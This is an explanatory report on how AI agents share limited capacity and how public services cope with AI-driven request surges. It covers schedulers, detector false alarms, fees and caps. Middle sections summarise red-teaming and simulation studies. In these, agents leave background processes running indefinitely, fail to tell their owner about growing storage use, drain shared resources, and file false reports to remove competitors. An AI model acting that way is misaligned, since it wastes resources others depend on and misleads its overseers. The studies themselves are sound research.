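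These results are good evidence for throttling only under overload and for letting people finish what they have started, but weaker evidence that FairServe can recognize abuse. Khan and colleagues treated users as abusive if they sent far more requests than normal, so the test shows only that FairServe restrained the heaviest users. Those users could include a researcher with a legitimate batch of documents.

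The exemption for interactions in progress also creates a problem, because an agent that handles the archive as one enormous interaction could keep going while the system blocks colleagues' new questions. FairServe would need a maximum size for an interaction, and whoever set it would again have to decide how large a legitimate job can be.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if abuse is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 heavy requests are abusive, and that a detector is right 95% of the time about both abusive and honest requests. It flags 9.5 of the abusive requests on average, and 5% of the 9,990 honest ones, which is 499.5. Therefore

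share of flagged requests that are abusive = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 499.5) = 1.9%

Of about 509 people whose requests the detector flags, roughly 500 have done nothing wrong. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each case would need 85 hours to find the nine or ten abusive requests.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to software that detects intrusions. In Axelsson's example, a small computer installation produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 result from intrusions. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even software that caught every intrusion could falsely flag only one in 100,000 harmless entries. Axelsson doubted that any system could achieve this, and expected security staff to start ignoring alarms if most were false.

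The result depends mainly on how common abuse is and how often the detector flags honest requests. The detector is assumed to catch 95% of abuse in every case in the table.

| Abusive requests per 10,000 | Flags that are correct if 5% of honest requests trigger an alarm | Flags that are correct if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9% | 49% |
| 100 | 16% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 99% |

An employer that knows all its staff is probably near the top of the table, and a free public service that attracts resellers could be near the bottom. The same detector might then be useless for the employer and adequate for the public service.

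The growth check that Zhang and colleagues tested gave false alarms in 0.19% of harmless runs. If ten of 10,000 requests were abusive and the check caught them all, it would also flag about 19 honest ones, so about a third of its flags would be correct. This assumes that honest heavy requests trigger the check no more often than the harmless runs in the test did. The fixed step limit stopped all 60 of the longer jobs, which suggests that detectors may do much worse on honest heavy requests.

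A second check could improve accuracy if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Another 95% accurate detector, applied only to the 509 flagged requests, would leave about 9 abusive and 25 honest ones flagged, so 27% of the flags would be correct. But two detectors that both rely on request size will tend to make the same mistakes. Asking the user for a reason provides different information, but a dishonest user can invent one.

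### Slowing a flagged job or refusing it

Such a flag catches about 53 honest requests for every abusive one (499.5 ÷ 9.5). Refusing is better than throttling only if the extra harm it prevents per abusive request is more than 53 times the extra harm it does to each honest user. That is rarely true when throttling already protects other people.

If a detector wrongly flags the archive job and the scheduler moves it to the lowest priority, the job still finishes as early as it would under equal shares, whether the office is quiet or busy until five. The owner loses little beyond partial results during a busy day. If the agent had refused the job, the owner would have no index.

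Low priority also works against someone who sends useless requests on purpose, because they get only capacity nobody else wants. The operator still needs a spending limit, and the scheduler has to treat all of a person's accounts as one.

An operator can also delay its decision. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. A shared assistant could throttle a job at the first alarm, let it continue while more evidence accumulates, and ask a person to review it before stopping it.

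Some requests, such as the 300 bookings at the permit office, do so much damage that slowing them down is not enough. The agent doesn't need an abuse detector to refuse those bookings, because it can see the damage in the office's calendar. It can base its refusal on that harm rather than on a statistical guess about the user's character. Impact-based refusal is defensible in such cases, but not as a general response to large or unusual requests.

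### Measurements that would settle the question

The most important missing number is the share of heavy requests that are abusive. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts but not its total number of accounts, and Khan and colleagues kept the exact volume of Copilot traffic confidential. An operator can't estimate the rate from flagged requests alone, because they exclude the abuse its detector misses. It should review a random sample of heavy requests. If reviewers find no abuse among n requests, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, so they would need about 3,000 requests with no abuse to show that the rate is below one in 1,000.

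Researchers also need to measure false alarms on large honest jobs, such as indexing archives, analysing data or translating long documents. Showing a rate below 0.1% would again take about 3,000 such jobs without a false alarm. The sample should include people who share a network or an account, because detectors are likely to make more mistakes about them. Tests should also let attackers adapt to the detector. Zhang and colleagues built some sequences of calls to stay just below particular thresholds, and at least one of the four checks caught each of them. But they replayed these sequences offline, so an attacker could not adapt to the checks.

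Finally, an operator could compare throttling with refusal by randomly assigning one or the other to flagged requests that pose no risk of irreversible harm. It would record how long other people wait, how many deadlines the flagged users miss and how many appeals succeed. If throttling alone keeps everyone else's wait below the operator's maximum, such as two minutes, the operator doesn't need to refuse these requests to protect other users.

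## Whether agents hold back without enforced limits

A scheduler can slow the archive job no matter how the agent behaves. Without one, the nineteen colleagues depend on the agent to start fewer helpers, wait while the office is busy and stop when the work is done. Leaving this to the agent would save the operator the work of building and adjusting limits. It could also protect websites and public offices, which the workplace's scheduler doesn't cover. But it works only if agents take less than they could.

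### Four agents and one energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model share a simulated reserve of electricity for 24 rounds. Each agent managed the supply of one user, who had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needed 10 at night. The agent could keep the surplus in a private battery or add it to the shared reserve. At night it could switch off some of the user's demand or draw on the reserve, and the grid supplied any remaining shortfall. The agents could see the level of the reserve, but they couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken.

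Each agent was instructed to keep its own user supplied throughout the run, with as little grid power and switching off as possible. The prompt included a note that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to preserve the reserve.

The reserve refilled every day in the way a fish population grows back:

refill = r × S × (1 − S ÷ K)

S is the amount in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the renewal rate. The refill peaks at rK ÷ 4, when S is half of K. In the scarcest setting, K was 60 kWh and r was 0.611, so the peak was 9.17 kWh a round. Even an agent that saved its whole surplus was 2.75 kWh short each night. The combined shortfall for all four agents was 11 kWh, 1.2 times the peak refill.

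When peak renewal covered this shortfall, the reserve stayed at or very near a sustainable level with every model. In the scarcest setting, it was almost completely depleted in 29 of 30 runs.

| Model | Requests in rounds 1–12, relative to peak renewal | Runs that emptied the reserve | Average round in which it was first empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.04 | 10 of 10 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.48 | 9 of 10 | 17.0 |
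| Grok-4.3 | 1.11 | 10 of 10 | 14.3 |

The early requests averaged about 11.1 kWh a round, or 1.21 times peak renewal. The agents were short 11 kWh, so on average they requested about as much as they would have from a plentiful reserve. The GPT agents requested somewhat less, but still too much.

The agents could have avoided this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a planner concerned with the whole group's supply would do, and the planner kept the reserve at a sustainable level. With the reserve full, the agents together would have had to give up only 11 − 9.17 = 1.83 kWh a round, less than 5% of their nighttime demand.

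Selfishness alone doesn't explain the result either. In a second calculation, agents that cared only about their own supply also preserved the reserve, provided each round counted 95% as much as the one before. At 90% they drained it, much as the models did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore compare the models to impatient planners, though they note that a poor understanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern.

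More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. Gemini's average shortfall below the sustainable level fell from 45.5% to 10.2%, but GPT's and Grok's didn't change significantly.

The experiment shows that agents told to look after their own users can overuse a resource they will need later. It doesn't show that agents ignore requests to conserve, because they received none. All four agents also had the same needs, so none monopolized the reserve the way the archive job takes over an assistant. The reserve resembles a monthly token budget more than a processor, because early overuse leaves less for later.

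### Talking it over

The energy experiment builds on GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used to test fifteen models. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the fish population collapses.

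The five agents can each catch ten tons a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons left double to 100. If they each catch twelve, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, so trying to catch 60 tons again empties it.

Most of the models emptied it in the first month. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs, averaged over the lake and two similar scenarios. Piatti and colleagues then changed the conditions in three ways:

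- When four of the better models could no longer discuss their catches, overuse rose by 22%.
- When a newcomer with instructions to maximize its own profit joined four established agents, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.
- When every agent's memory contained a sentence about what would happen "if everyone takes more than" a certain amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average.

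The added sentence is the best evidence in GovSim that a prompt can produce restraint. Piatti and colleagues took the idea from moral philosophy, where a person tests an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. But the sentence also stated the sustainable amount, which may have helped the agents more than the moral argument did. Many of the models couldn't work out that amount themselves. When a model had to choose a catch without any discussion, it picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

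Better arithmetic should therefore make newer models better at this, and the 2024 failures are weak evidence about today's best models. Still, the small 2026 models in the energy experiment drained their reserve even though the prompt gave them its level and the expected inflow.

Discussion doesn't always end in agreement. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a version of GovSim could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule could penalize large catches or expel an agent. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group and then voted them down.

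### From four agents to hundreds

A shared service in a workplace has more than five users, and a public one may have thousands. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from the case of many assistants that share a rate-limited service and cannot negotiate. To simulate large groups with less compute, they had each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, which played the game without further model calls. They asked for a strategy that put the group first in half of the prompts and a selfish one in the other half.

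In the game closest to shared capacity, each of n players takes either 1 ÷ 2n or 1 ÷ n of a stock every round. If everyone takes the smaller amount, the stock grows back completely. Growth depends on what is left, R, and on the maximum stock, K:

next stock = R + 2R × (1 − R ÷ K), up to K

Suppose one player doubles its take while the rest hold back. In a group of four, R is 3/8 of K and the next stock is 84% of K, so the greedy player soon notices its own takings fall. In a group of 64, R is 63/128 of K and the next stock is over 99% of K, so the greedy player gets twice as much as the others and loses almost nothing. If all 64 players double their take for this reason, they exhaust the stock in one round.

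Instructions made a large difference. When every strategy in a group came from a prompt to put the group first, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every group size up to 256, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies achieved only half of the possible benefit in groups of 64.

In large groups, most users didn't keep the cooperative instructions once they could change them. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of more successful users. In the stock game, groups of four settled at 91 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best). Groups of 64 settled at 15, and only 19% of users still told their assistants to put the group first. The same thing could happen at work if a colleague found that telling an assistant to "ignore everyone else" got reports finished sooner, and told others.

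These results depend on simplifications. The players had two options per round and couldn't talk, and the programs couldn't revise their strategies beyond what their code allowed. Real users may also keep considerate instructions out of decency or habit. But whether or not the agents are language models, an agent's restraint benefits its own user less as the group gets larger.

### Norms that some agents break

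An operator could write norms into every agent's instructions and punish violations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tried this in a simulated fishery, a social media market and a competition between chatbots. All the agents received the norms, but half ran on a model that they had trained further on bad advice or insecure code. This training was unrelated to the three settings, yet these agents broke the norms much more often than the others.

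Every agent could report violations, and in the simplest version a single report permanently removed the accused agent. In the market and the chatbot competition, the badly trained agents used false reports to get rid of competitors, and well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as the offenders. In the fishery, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, presumably because overfishing by others reduced their catch.

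A better version kept a reliability score for each agent and increased the penalties for repeated false reports. It removed the same share of offenders but half as many well-behaved agents. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that such systems work only if their designers expect agents to exploit them. For a shared assistant, a program that counts tokens is simpler because it doesn't rely on accusations.

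### Agents that were left running

In simulated games, an agent shows restraint by choosing a number. A working agent also has to notice that a process is still running and be able to stop it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents, running on either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, that had their own virtual machines, email, chat and almost unrestricted control of their files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave.

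One researcher, who had no authority over the agents, tried four ways to trap them in a loop. The first failed because an agent called Ash, told to keep checking its files until nothing changed, stopped after about three minutes. Next, the researcher asked Ash to record the time of each check in the file it was checking. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed "Resource waste" among the problems, but it left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

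In the third attempt, a second agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but corrected itself in about six minutes. For the fourth, the researcher told the two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a further question. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Stopping them would have taken a limit on the number of exchanges rather than a cap on tokens per hour, since they had used only a fiftieth of the tokens the archive job needs.

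Another researcher sent two agents emails with attachments of about ten megabytes each. The mail server stopped working after roughly ten emails. The agents had also been adding to a file about their conversations with the researcher, who had asked them to keep it. They didn't warn their owner that storage use was growing.

The clearest case of an agent meaning to stop but being unable to came after Ash had published researchers' names without their consent. One of the researchers pressured Ash until it agreed to leave the chat server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but each time it answered the next person who wrote to it. It had no way to mute a conversation or ignore new messages. Shapira and colleagues comment that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed here.

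These cases show that such failures can happen outside a simulation, but not how often, because Shapira and colleagues looked for weaknesses and didn't try to estimate failure rates. The agent software was also early-stage, and its scheduled tasks often failed to start. Some failures happened because agents followed their instructions too faithfully, such as when nobody had told the two chatting agents to stop. An operator can prevent most of the failures with ordinary software, such as an expiry time for every background program, a storage quota for each sender and a mute button that the agent can press.

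### When every agent gets the same signal

An agent willing to hold back still needs to know when to do so. It could learn this from load signals, such as marks on replies during busy periods. But if all agents receive the same signal, they may all react the same way.

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), sixteen agents chose between two simulated servers. Server A could complete six jobs per round and server B two, so sixteen jobs needed at least two rounds. Each agent had instructions to finish its own job before a deadline. When agents running GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all sixteen chose A. The ten whose requests failed moved to B, the eight that failed there went back to A, and the work took four rounds. The jobs finished sooner when the agents couldn't see the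 request counts.

The agents could also wait, and in this test they did so in 3 of 784 decisions. This isn't surprising, since waiting would have helped only the other agents.

In a later test, server A had been out of order and had just recovered. Nine agents had one round left before the deadline, with the same capacities as before:

jobs completed = the smaller of (requests to A, 6) + the smaller of (requests to B, 2)

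Seven requests to A and two to B would complete eight jobs. Ezaki and colleagues showed all the agents an accurate, useful record of a successful request to A. Four of the five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at medium reasoning, then sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A, completing six jobs and leaving B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many requests to B and completed fewer than five jobs on average. Claude Haiku 5.5 still chose A every time even when the prompt said nine agents were competing.

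Giving each agent a different random number, with no explanation, raised the average to about 7.4 jobs for Sol and Gemini but barely changed the choices of Haiku and Luna. Giving all nine agents the same number made Sol's result worse. The difference between the agents helped because it let them stop all making the same choice.

A workplace could run into this problem when it publishes a forecast of quiet hours. Suppose five people each have an archive to index, and all five agents read that demand is lowest at midnight. If they all start then, the 15 hours of work last until three in the afternoon, and the assistant is idle from five in the evening until midnight. If the operator's software staggers the jobs from five in the evening, all five are done by eight in the morning.

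Load information can also help agents notice that a server is working again. While server A was recovering, an official status report still listed it as unavailable, and only request counts showed that it was working. Under one set of instructions, Haiku's agents missed 19.8% of their deadlines with the counts and 74.0% without them. Operators should therefore provide load signals but let a program divide capacity, or at least add random delays so that agents don't all respond at once.

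### A scheduler outside the agents

In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started eleven Claude Code agents that shared one access key (*HIVEMIND*, 2026). Three failed because of dropped connections or server errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens. Agyemang and colleagues estimate that all eleven would have finished if each had started five seconds after the last.

They then built HiveMind, a program that sits between the agents and the provider. The agents need no changes, because they send their calls to HiveMind as if it were the provider. HiveMind limits how many calls are open at once and adjusts that limit according to the service's response time:

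- If the average response time is within the target, the new limit is the old one + 0.5.
- If responses are too slow or an error arrives, the new limit is the old one × 0.5.

If the limit is eight calls, a single error cuts it to four, and it takes eight good readings to return to eight. The limit falls quickly because an overload makes itself worse, which is also why TCP halves its rate, but it can rise slowly because unused capacity does no harm. If at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, HiveMind rejects all calls for ten seconds and then sends a single one to test whether the service has recovered.

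Agyemang and colleagues compared agents with and without HiveMind on a simulated service. With five agents, both setups ran without trouble. In six tests with 10 to 50 agents, 72 to 100% of agents failed without HiveMind, compared with 0 to 18% with it. Agents took longer under HiveMind because it spread their calls over time.

Switching off parts of the program showed which ones mattered. The test used eleven agents and a service where 13% of calls failed at random.

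| Parts in use | Agents that failed, of 11 |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| All except admission control (the limit on open calls) | 0 |
| All except the rule that adjusts the limit | 1 |
| All except retries | 7 |
| Admission control only | 9 |

Admission control alone did poorly because it prevents crowding but doesn't recover from failed calls. It can't stop random failures, and a few open calls in quick succession can still exceed a limit on requests per minute. Each simulated agent gave up at its first error. If failures are independent, an agent that makes ten calls, each with a 13% chance of failing, has only a 25% chance (0.87¹⁰) of completing them all. If HiveMind makes up to three attempts at each call, that chance rises to about 98%.

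Agents could also retry by themselves, but they might all do so at once. HiveMind prevents this by sending retries through the same queue as other calls.

These figures are weak evidence of how much an operator would gain. The agents were scripts designed to stop at the first error, so the comparison overstates how often an agent that can recover would fail. The same eleven-agent set-up produced two failures under HiveMind in the main test and none in the later one, so differences of one or two agents mean little. Agyemang and colleagues also tried HiveMind with real models on local servers, but those servers queue requests themselves, and no agent failed in the final runs with or without HiveMind. They haven't tested it under a cloud provider's real limits.

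The experiment shows that outside control can work without any cooperation from the agents. But the scripts had no way to hold back, so it also can't establish whether language models would.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, applied a similar rule to real models on real processors. Their program limits how many agents are active, based on how full the memory is and how often an agent's earlier text is still stored there when the model needs it. In one run with too many agents, rereading text that was no longer stored took 49.1% of the total time. The program increased output by up to 4.09 times with one model and 1.90 times with another.

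Chen and colleagues say a fixed number of agents would work less well than one that changes during the work, because each conversation takes up more memory as it grows. A number low enough to avoid congestion late in the work leaves memory unused at the start. However, their tests measured total output for large batches of work, so they don't show how long any one user would have waited.

### Training and telling models to conserve

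Supporters of model restraint can reply that most of these cases did not test it fairly. The energy agents were not told to conserve, and the agents that talked for nine days were told to keep talking. Agents often showed consideration when researchers asked for it. Adding one sentence to the prompt made GovSim's resources last four months longer, and prompts to put the group first gave good results even in groups of 256. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models on documents that call for considerate behaviour, and a short prompt in an experiment can only imitate that training.

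Precise instructions can even match an enforced rule. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number between 0 and 1 and told those with a number below 0.22 to use server B and the rest to use A. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. But Luna did no better with this complete rule than with one that left most agents free to choose. Responses also varied over time. Without the success record, Haiku chose A in 26% of decisions in one round of tests and 45% in another, although the prompt and model name were the same. An operator that relies on instructions would have to keep testing the particular model it uses.

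Training has a similar weakness. Agents that Ye and Steinhardt trained on bad advice became worse at following norms the training never mentioned. This suggests that later training for another purpose could weaken considerate habits, but also that such habits may spread to new situations.

Even a small failure rate matters when each failure causes long delays. If the staff start 200 large jobs a year and the agent holds back in 99% of them, the other two could each delay nineteen colleagues by three hours, for a total of 114 hours. A scheduler that allocates equal shares would prevent this and would hardly slow the 198 jobs in which the agent holds back anyway. An operator that can easily enforce a limit has little reason to rely on the agent alone.

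But an operator's scheduler doesn't cover outside websites. If a site sets no limits of its own, the agent's restraint may be the only protection, so restraint is worth training and testing for even if it can't replace a scheduler.

### Testing the same agents with and without limits

Researchers would have to vary the instructions, load signals and enforced limits for the same agents under the same load to find out how much models can restrain themselves. Existing experiments each cover part of this.

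| Experiment | Instructions | Information about load | Enforced limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Unchanged | Always shown | None |
| Piatti and colleagues | With or without one sentence | Sustainable amount included in that sentence | None |
| Willis and colleagues | Group first or selfish | Unchanged | None |
| Ezaki and colleagues | With or without a rule for choosing | Shown or hidden | Server capacity only |
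| Agyemang and colleagues | None, since the agents were scripts | Unchanged | On or off |

With two options for each of the three factors, researchers could test all eight combinations on the archive job while nineteen simulated colleagues send requests at the usual rates. They would run each combination on an ordinary morning, in a busy hour and at midnight. For every run, they would record how long the colleagues wait, when the archive is finished and how much capacity stays unused while someone is waiting. The midnight runs would show whether agents hold back unnecessarily.

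If instructions and load signals keep every colleague's wait below two minutes without a scheduler, the model's own restraint is enough for that workload. About 300 runs in which no wait reached two minutes would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the waits are acceptable only with the scheduler on, software has to impose the limit. The researchers should then make the task harder by having the archive's owner tell the agent to hurry, starting several large jobs at once, and adding one agent that ignores everyone else.

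The test should also include a resource the scheduler doesn't control, such as the old records server. If researchers measured only the delays at the assistant, they could conclude that the scheduler makes the agent's instructions unnecessary, even while people at the public counter still waited an hour for a file.

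## Who loses when access is limited

A limit that slows the archive job delays its owner's index by a few hours, but one that keeps someone from challenging a benefits decision may leave them unable to pay the rent. Supporters say limits protect many people from a few who take too much, and critics say limits shut out people with good claims. Who is right depends largely on whether a few people send many requests each or many people send one. The best evidence comes from public bodies, whose scarce resource is staff time.

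### Agentic flooding

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines *agentic flooding* as AI agents causing a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, substantially straining it. The paper counts ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

Such a surge can happen without anyone behaving badly. In the simple economic model that Schmitz and colleagues use, a person applies if

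chance of success × value of the benefit > cost of applying

Suppose a €100 claim has a 30% chance of success, so it brings in €30 on average. Someone who values the afternoon needed to write the letter at €80 won't apply, but will if a chatbot reduces the effort to the equivalent of €5.

Some services depend on people not applying. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, and some governments knowingly tolerate or even maintain paperwork that discourages applicants. Part of a surge in applications may therefore come from people who were already entitled to help.

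### From 2,288 services to 84 cases

Schmitz and colleagues searched for flooding in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, health and justice.

1. A language model with web search named 2,288 services that might be affected. A human reviewer discarded 78 of them.
2. For each of the others, one model collected evidence and another criticized it, for up to five rounds.
3. The reviewer checked every recommendation to keep or remove a case.

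Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make applying easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty-five cases met all three criteria, for a total of 84 across 11 jurisdictions. The third criterion excluded the most cases.

Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In the other 26, only outside sources such as newspapers or professional journals blamed it. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Both happened in 42 cases, so 34 involved only longer or more complex requests and 8 involved only more requests.

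In most cases, ordinary people acted in good faith. The exceptions included Brazilians who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and organized campaigns that sent information requests or voter registration challenges in bulk. In 87% of cases, a model helped someone produce text with little effort, and in almost all cases people handled the rest of the process themselves. The dataset therefore contains little evidence about agents that submit requests on their own.

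Schmitz and colleagues stress that their method cannot support a causal claim. They looked only for services with a surge, and demand has many causes. Syzov (2026), in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*, reports that complaints to the UK's housing ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and that most of the 84 cases were roughly flat until 2022. But only 25 have yearly figures, and some of those rises began before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Officials also notice a long, polished letter more easily than a short form filled in by an agent, so the dataset may overstate the share of long requests.

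### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits such as pensions, health insurance and basic income support. Proceedings are usually free for the claimant, and nobody needs a lawyer, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). In 2025 ordinary suits rose by 10%, while urgent applications, which ask for a provisional ruling while the main dispute continues, rose by 47%.

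The social court in Duisburg, Germany, which serves 2.3 million people, received 1,080 urgent applications in 2025, 53.2% more than in 2024. It thinks AI was largely responsible for the increase (Sozialgericht Duisburg, *Pressebericht 2025*, 2026). Many applications came from people without a lawyer, who used free AI tools because they struggled with German or because few lawyers specialize in social law. The texts were often extremely long, and judges regularly found that they relied on invented laws or judgments. Schmitz and colleagues mention submissions to German social courts of more than 4,000 pages. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, warns that claimants may wait longer for a decision because judges have to examine all of this carefully.

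AI wasn't the only reason the Duisburg judges had more to do. The court also had fewer judges, the equivalent of 29.43 full-time in 2025, down from 31.33 in 2024. New cases of all kinds rose by 13%, but new cases per judge rose by 21%. Urgent applications about basic income support rose from 503 to 728, still well below the 1,273 filed in 2016. Across the surrounding state, people filed 66,308 suits in 2025, down from 89,384 in 2018, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

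The increase accelerated in 2026. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that the number of urgent cases against jobcentres, the offices that pay basic income support, was 125% higher from January to July than a year earlier. The study that Sell discusses suggests that growing financial pressure on people with low incomes may be another cause. The organizations that publicized the study support claimants, so they have reason to emphasize hardship, just as an overloaded court has reason to emphasize AI. Both causes could contribute, since a person who can't pay the rent has more need of a free chatbot.

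Other claimants in Duisburg may not have lost anything by the end of 2025. The average suit took 13.65 months, down from 14.8. But the court received 475 more cases than it finished, so its backlog grew by 4.4%, and delays may follow. Urgent applications take precedence, which leaves judges less time for other cases.

A limit would also have affected people with valid claims. In Duisburg, 33.4% of suits succeeded at least in part, so a limit that deterred 1,000 of them at random would have denied about 334 people a full or partial win. The success rate was lower for suits about basic income support, at 17.2%. In Saxony's social courts, authorities conceded 1,403 of the 8,565 suits that ended without a ruling, while claimants withdrew 5,643, according to Medienservice Sachsen.

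None of these figures separates AI-written claims from others. In an interview with Rath (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, the president of Germany's Federal Social Court speaks of AI-generated submissions that lead nowhere. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that AI improves claimants' chances. If those chances stay the same while more people claim, more people still get what they are owed.

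### Australian information requests

Anyone can ask the Australian government for documents under its freedom of information law. The government considered bringing back application fees, citing a wave of AI-generated requests. Its opponents in parliament called the changes undemocratic. Schmitz and colleagues classify this case as a rise in the number of requests.

The government introduced the Freedom of Information Amendment Bill in September 2025. The bill proposed to allow fees except when people asked for their own records, to end anonymous requests, and to let agencies refuse a request that would take more than 40 hours to process.

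These limits affect different people. A fee of A$50 per request would cost a campaign that sends 100 requests A$5,000, but it might also stop a tenant who wants to read one safety report. A ban on anonymous requests lets the agency count how many each person sends, but it exposes people who have reason to fear the agency. The 40-hour limit accounts for the staff time a request takes, which a fee per request does not. But a request can take many hours because it concerns a large scandal, and the agency that estimates the hours may prefer not to answer.

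### Why fees deter poorer people most

Saxony's justice minister is considering a fee for suits in the social courts, where some submissions run to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that Germany's justice ministers are examining a personal contribution for AI-written urgent applications. In 2020 the state of Hesse proposed a narrower charge of €30 at each level of court for people who file a large number of cases, according to Bumann's *Die spezifischen Rahmenbedingungen des Sozialrechts und ihre Auswirkungen für Intensivkläger*.

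A single adult on basic income support in Germany gets €563 a month, so a €30 fee would take 5.3% of it. For someone who takes home €3,000 a month, the same fee is 1%. A person with €10 left in the bank can't pay it, however good their claim is.

A fee mostly removes small claims, which aren't always weak, although its defenders can reply that a small charge makes people think twice about hopeless claims. With a €30 fee added to the earlier example, the €100 claim with a 30% chance costs €35 to pursue and brings in €30 on average, so the claimant gives up. A €2,000 claim with a 5% chance brings in €100 on average, so that claimant goes ahead.

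Refunding the fee to anyone who wins would help, because the expected charge becomes

expected fee = (1 − chance of success) × fee

The claimant with a 30% chance of winning then expects to pay €21, or €26 in total if their effort is counted as €5, and files after all. But they still need €30 in advance, unless the court waits until the case is decided and charges only those who lose.

Schmitz and colleagues expect that fees and similar obstacles would work, because they did in earlier surges, but would most deter people who are poorer, less digitally skilled or otherwise vulnerable. They base this on past research and didn't measure the effects of any response in their dataset. Paid priority also disadvantages people with the least money. Many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications, Schmitz and colleagues note.

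### What a cap per person can't do

A public body's workload is

workload = people × requests per person × staff time per request

A cap on requests limits how many each person can send, but not how many people send them or how long each one takes to answer. Suppose 100 people each send an office one letter a week, and each letter takes ten minutes to answer, for a total of about 17 hours of work. If AI makes the letters so long that each takes half an hour, the work grows to 50 hours. It also grows to 50 hours if 300 people send letters of the old length. A cap of one letter per person per week prevents neither increase, because nobody has exceeded it.

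Longer letters are a common complaint. Syzov reports that about half the emails one British MP's office receives are AI-generated in some form, and that a caseworker there says these take much longer to read and handle. An office can set a page limit, but a person with a complicated illness and several past decisions to contest may need more pages than someone whose rent the office miscalculated.

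Caps work better when a few people send many requests. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, received more than 40 applications from one researcher in a single round. In July 2025, the agency announced in the notice *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* that from 25 September it would accept no more than six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. It suspected that AI had written some of the applications, and said that relatively few applications came from people who submitted more than six a year.

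NIH knows who its applicants are and already limits the length of applications, so there are few ways around a cap on how many they can submit. Most researchers lose nothing, but someone with seven good ideas has to hold one back, although a large laboratory could submit it under a colleague's name.

Limits on the AI tools themselves also affect people unequally. If every resident could use a public assistant for 2,500 tokens an hour, a retired lawyer would hardly notice, but someone who needs it to translate a letter from a public office, explain the law and draft a reply might run out halfway through. Schmitz and colleagues point out that the most capable agents are paid services. Restricting access to AI could therefore mean that only people who can afford those agents are able to flood an office with requests.

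### Identity checks, better forms and AI processing

Public bodies can combine several responses, which differ in what they reduce and whom they burden.

| Response | Effect on more requests | Effect on longer requests | Who is likeliest to lose | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | Strong | Little | People with little money | Fast |
| Cap per person | Strong only if a few people send many | None | People with several valid claims | Fast if the office knows who is applying |
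| Identity check | Makes caps enforceable | None | People without documents or a suitable phone | Years, if no system exists |
| Structured form | Less work per request | Strong | People with unusual cases | Often years |
| AI processing | Less work per request | Less reading for staff | People whose requests the system misreads | Depends on the law |

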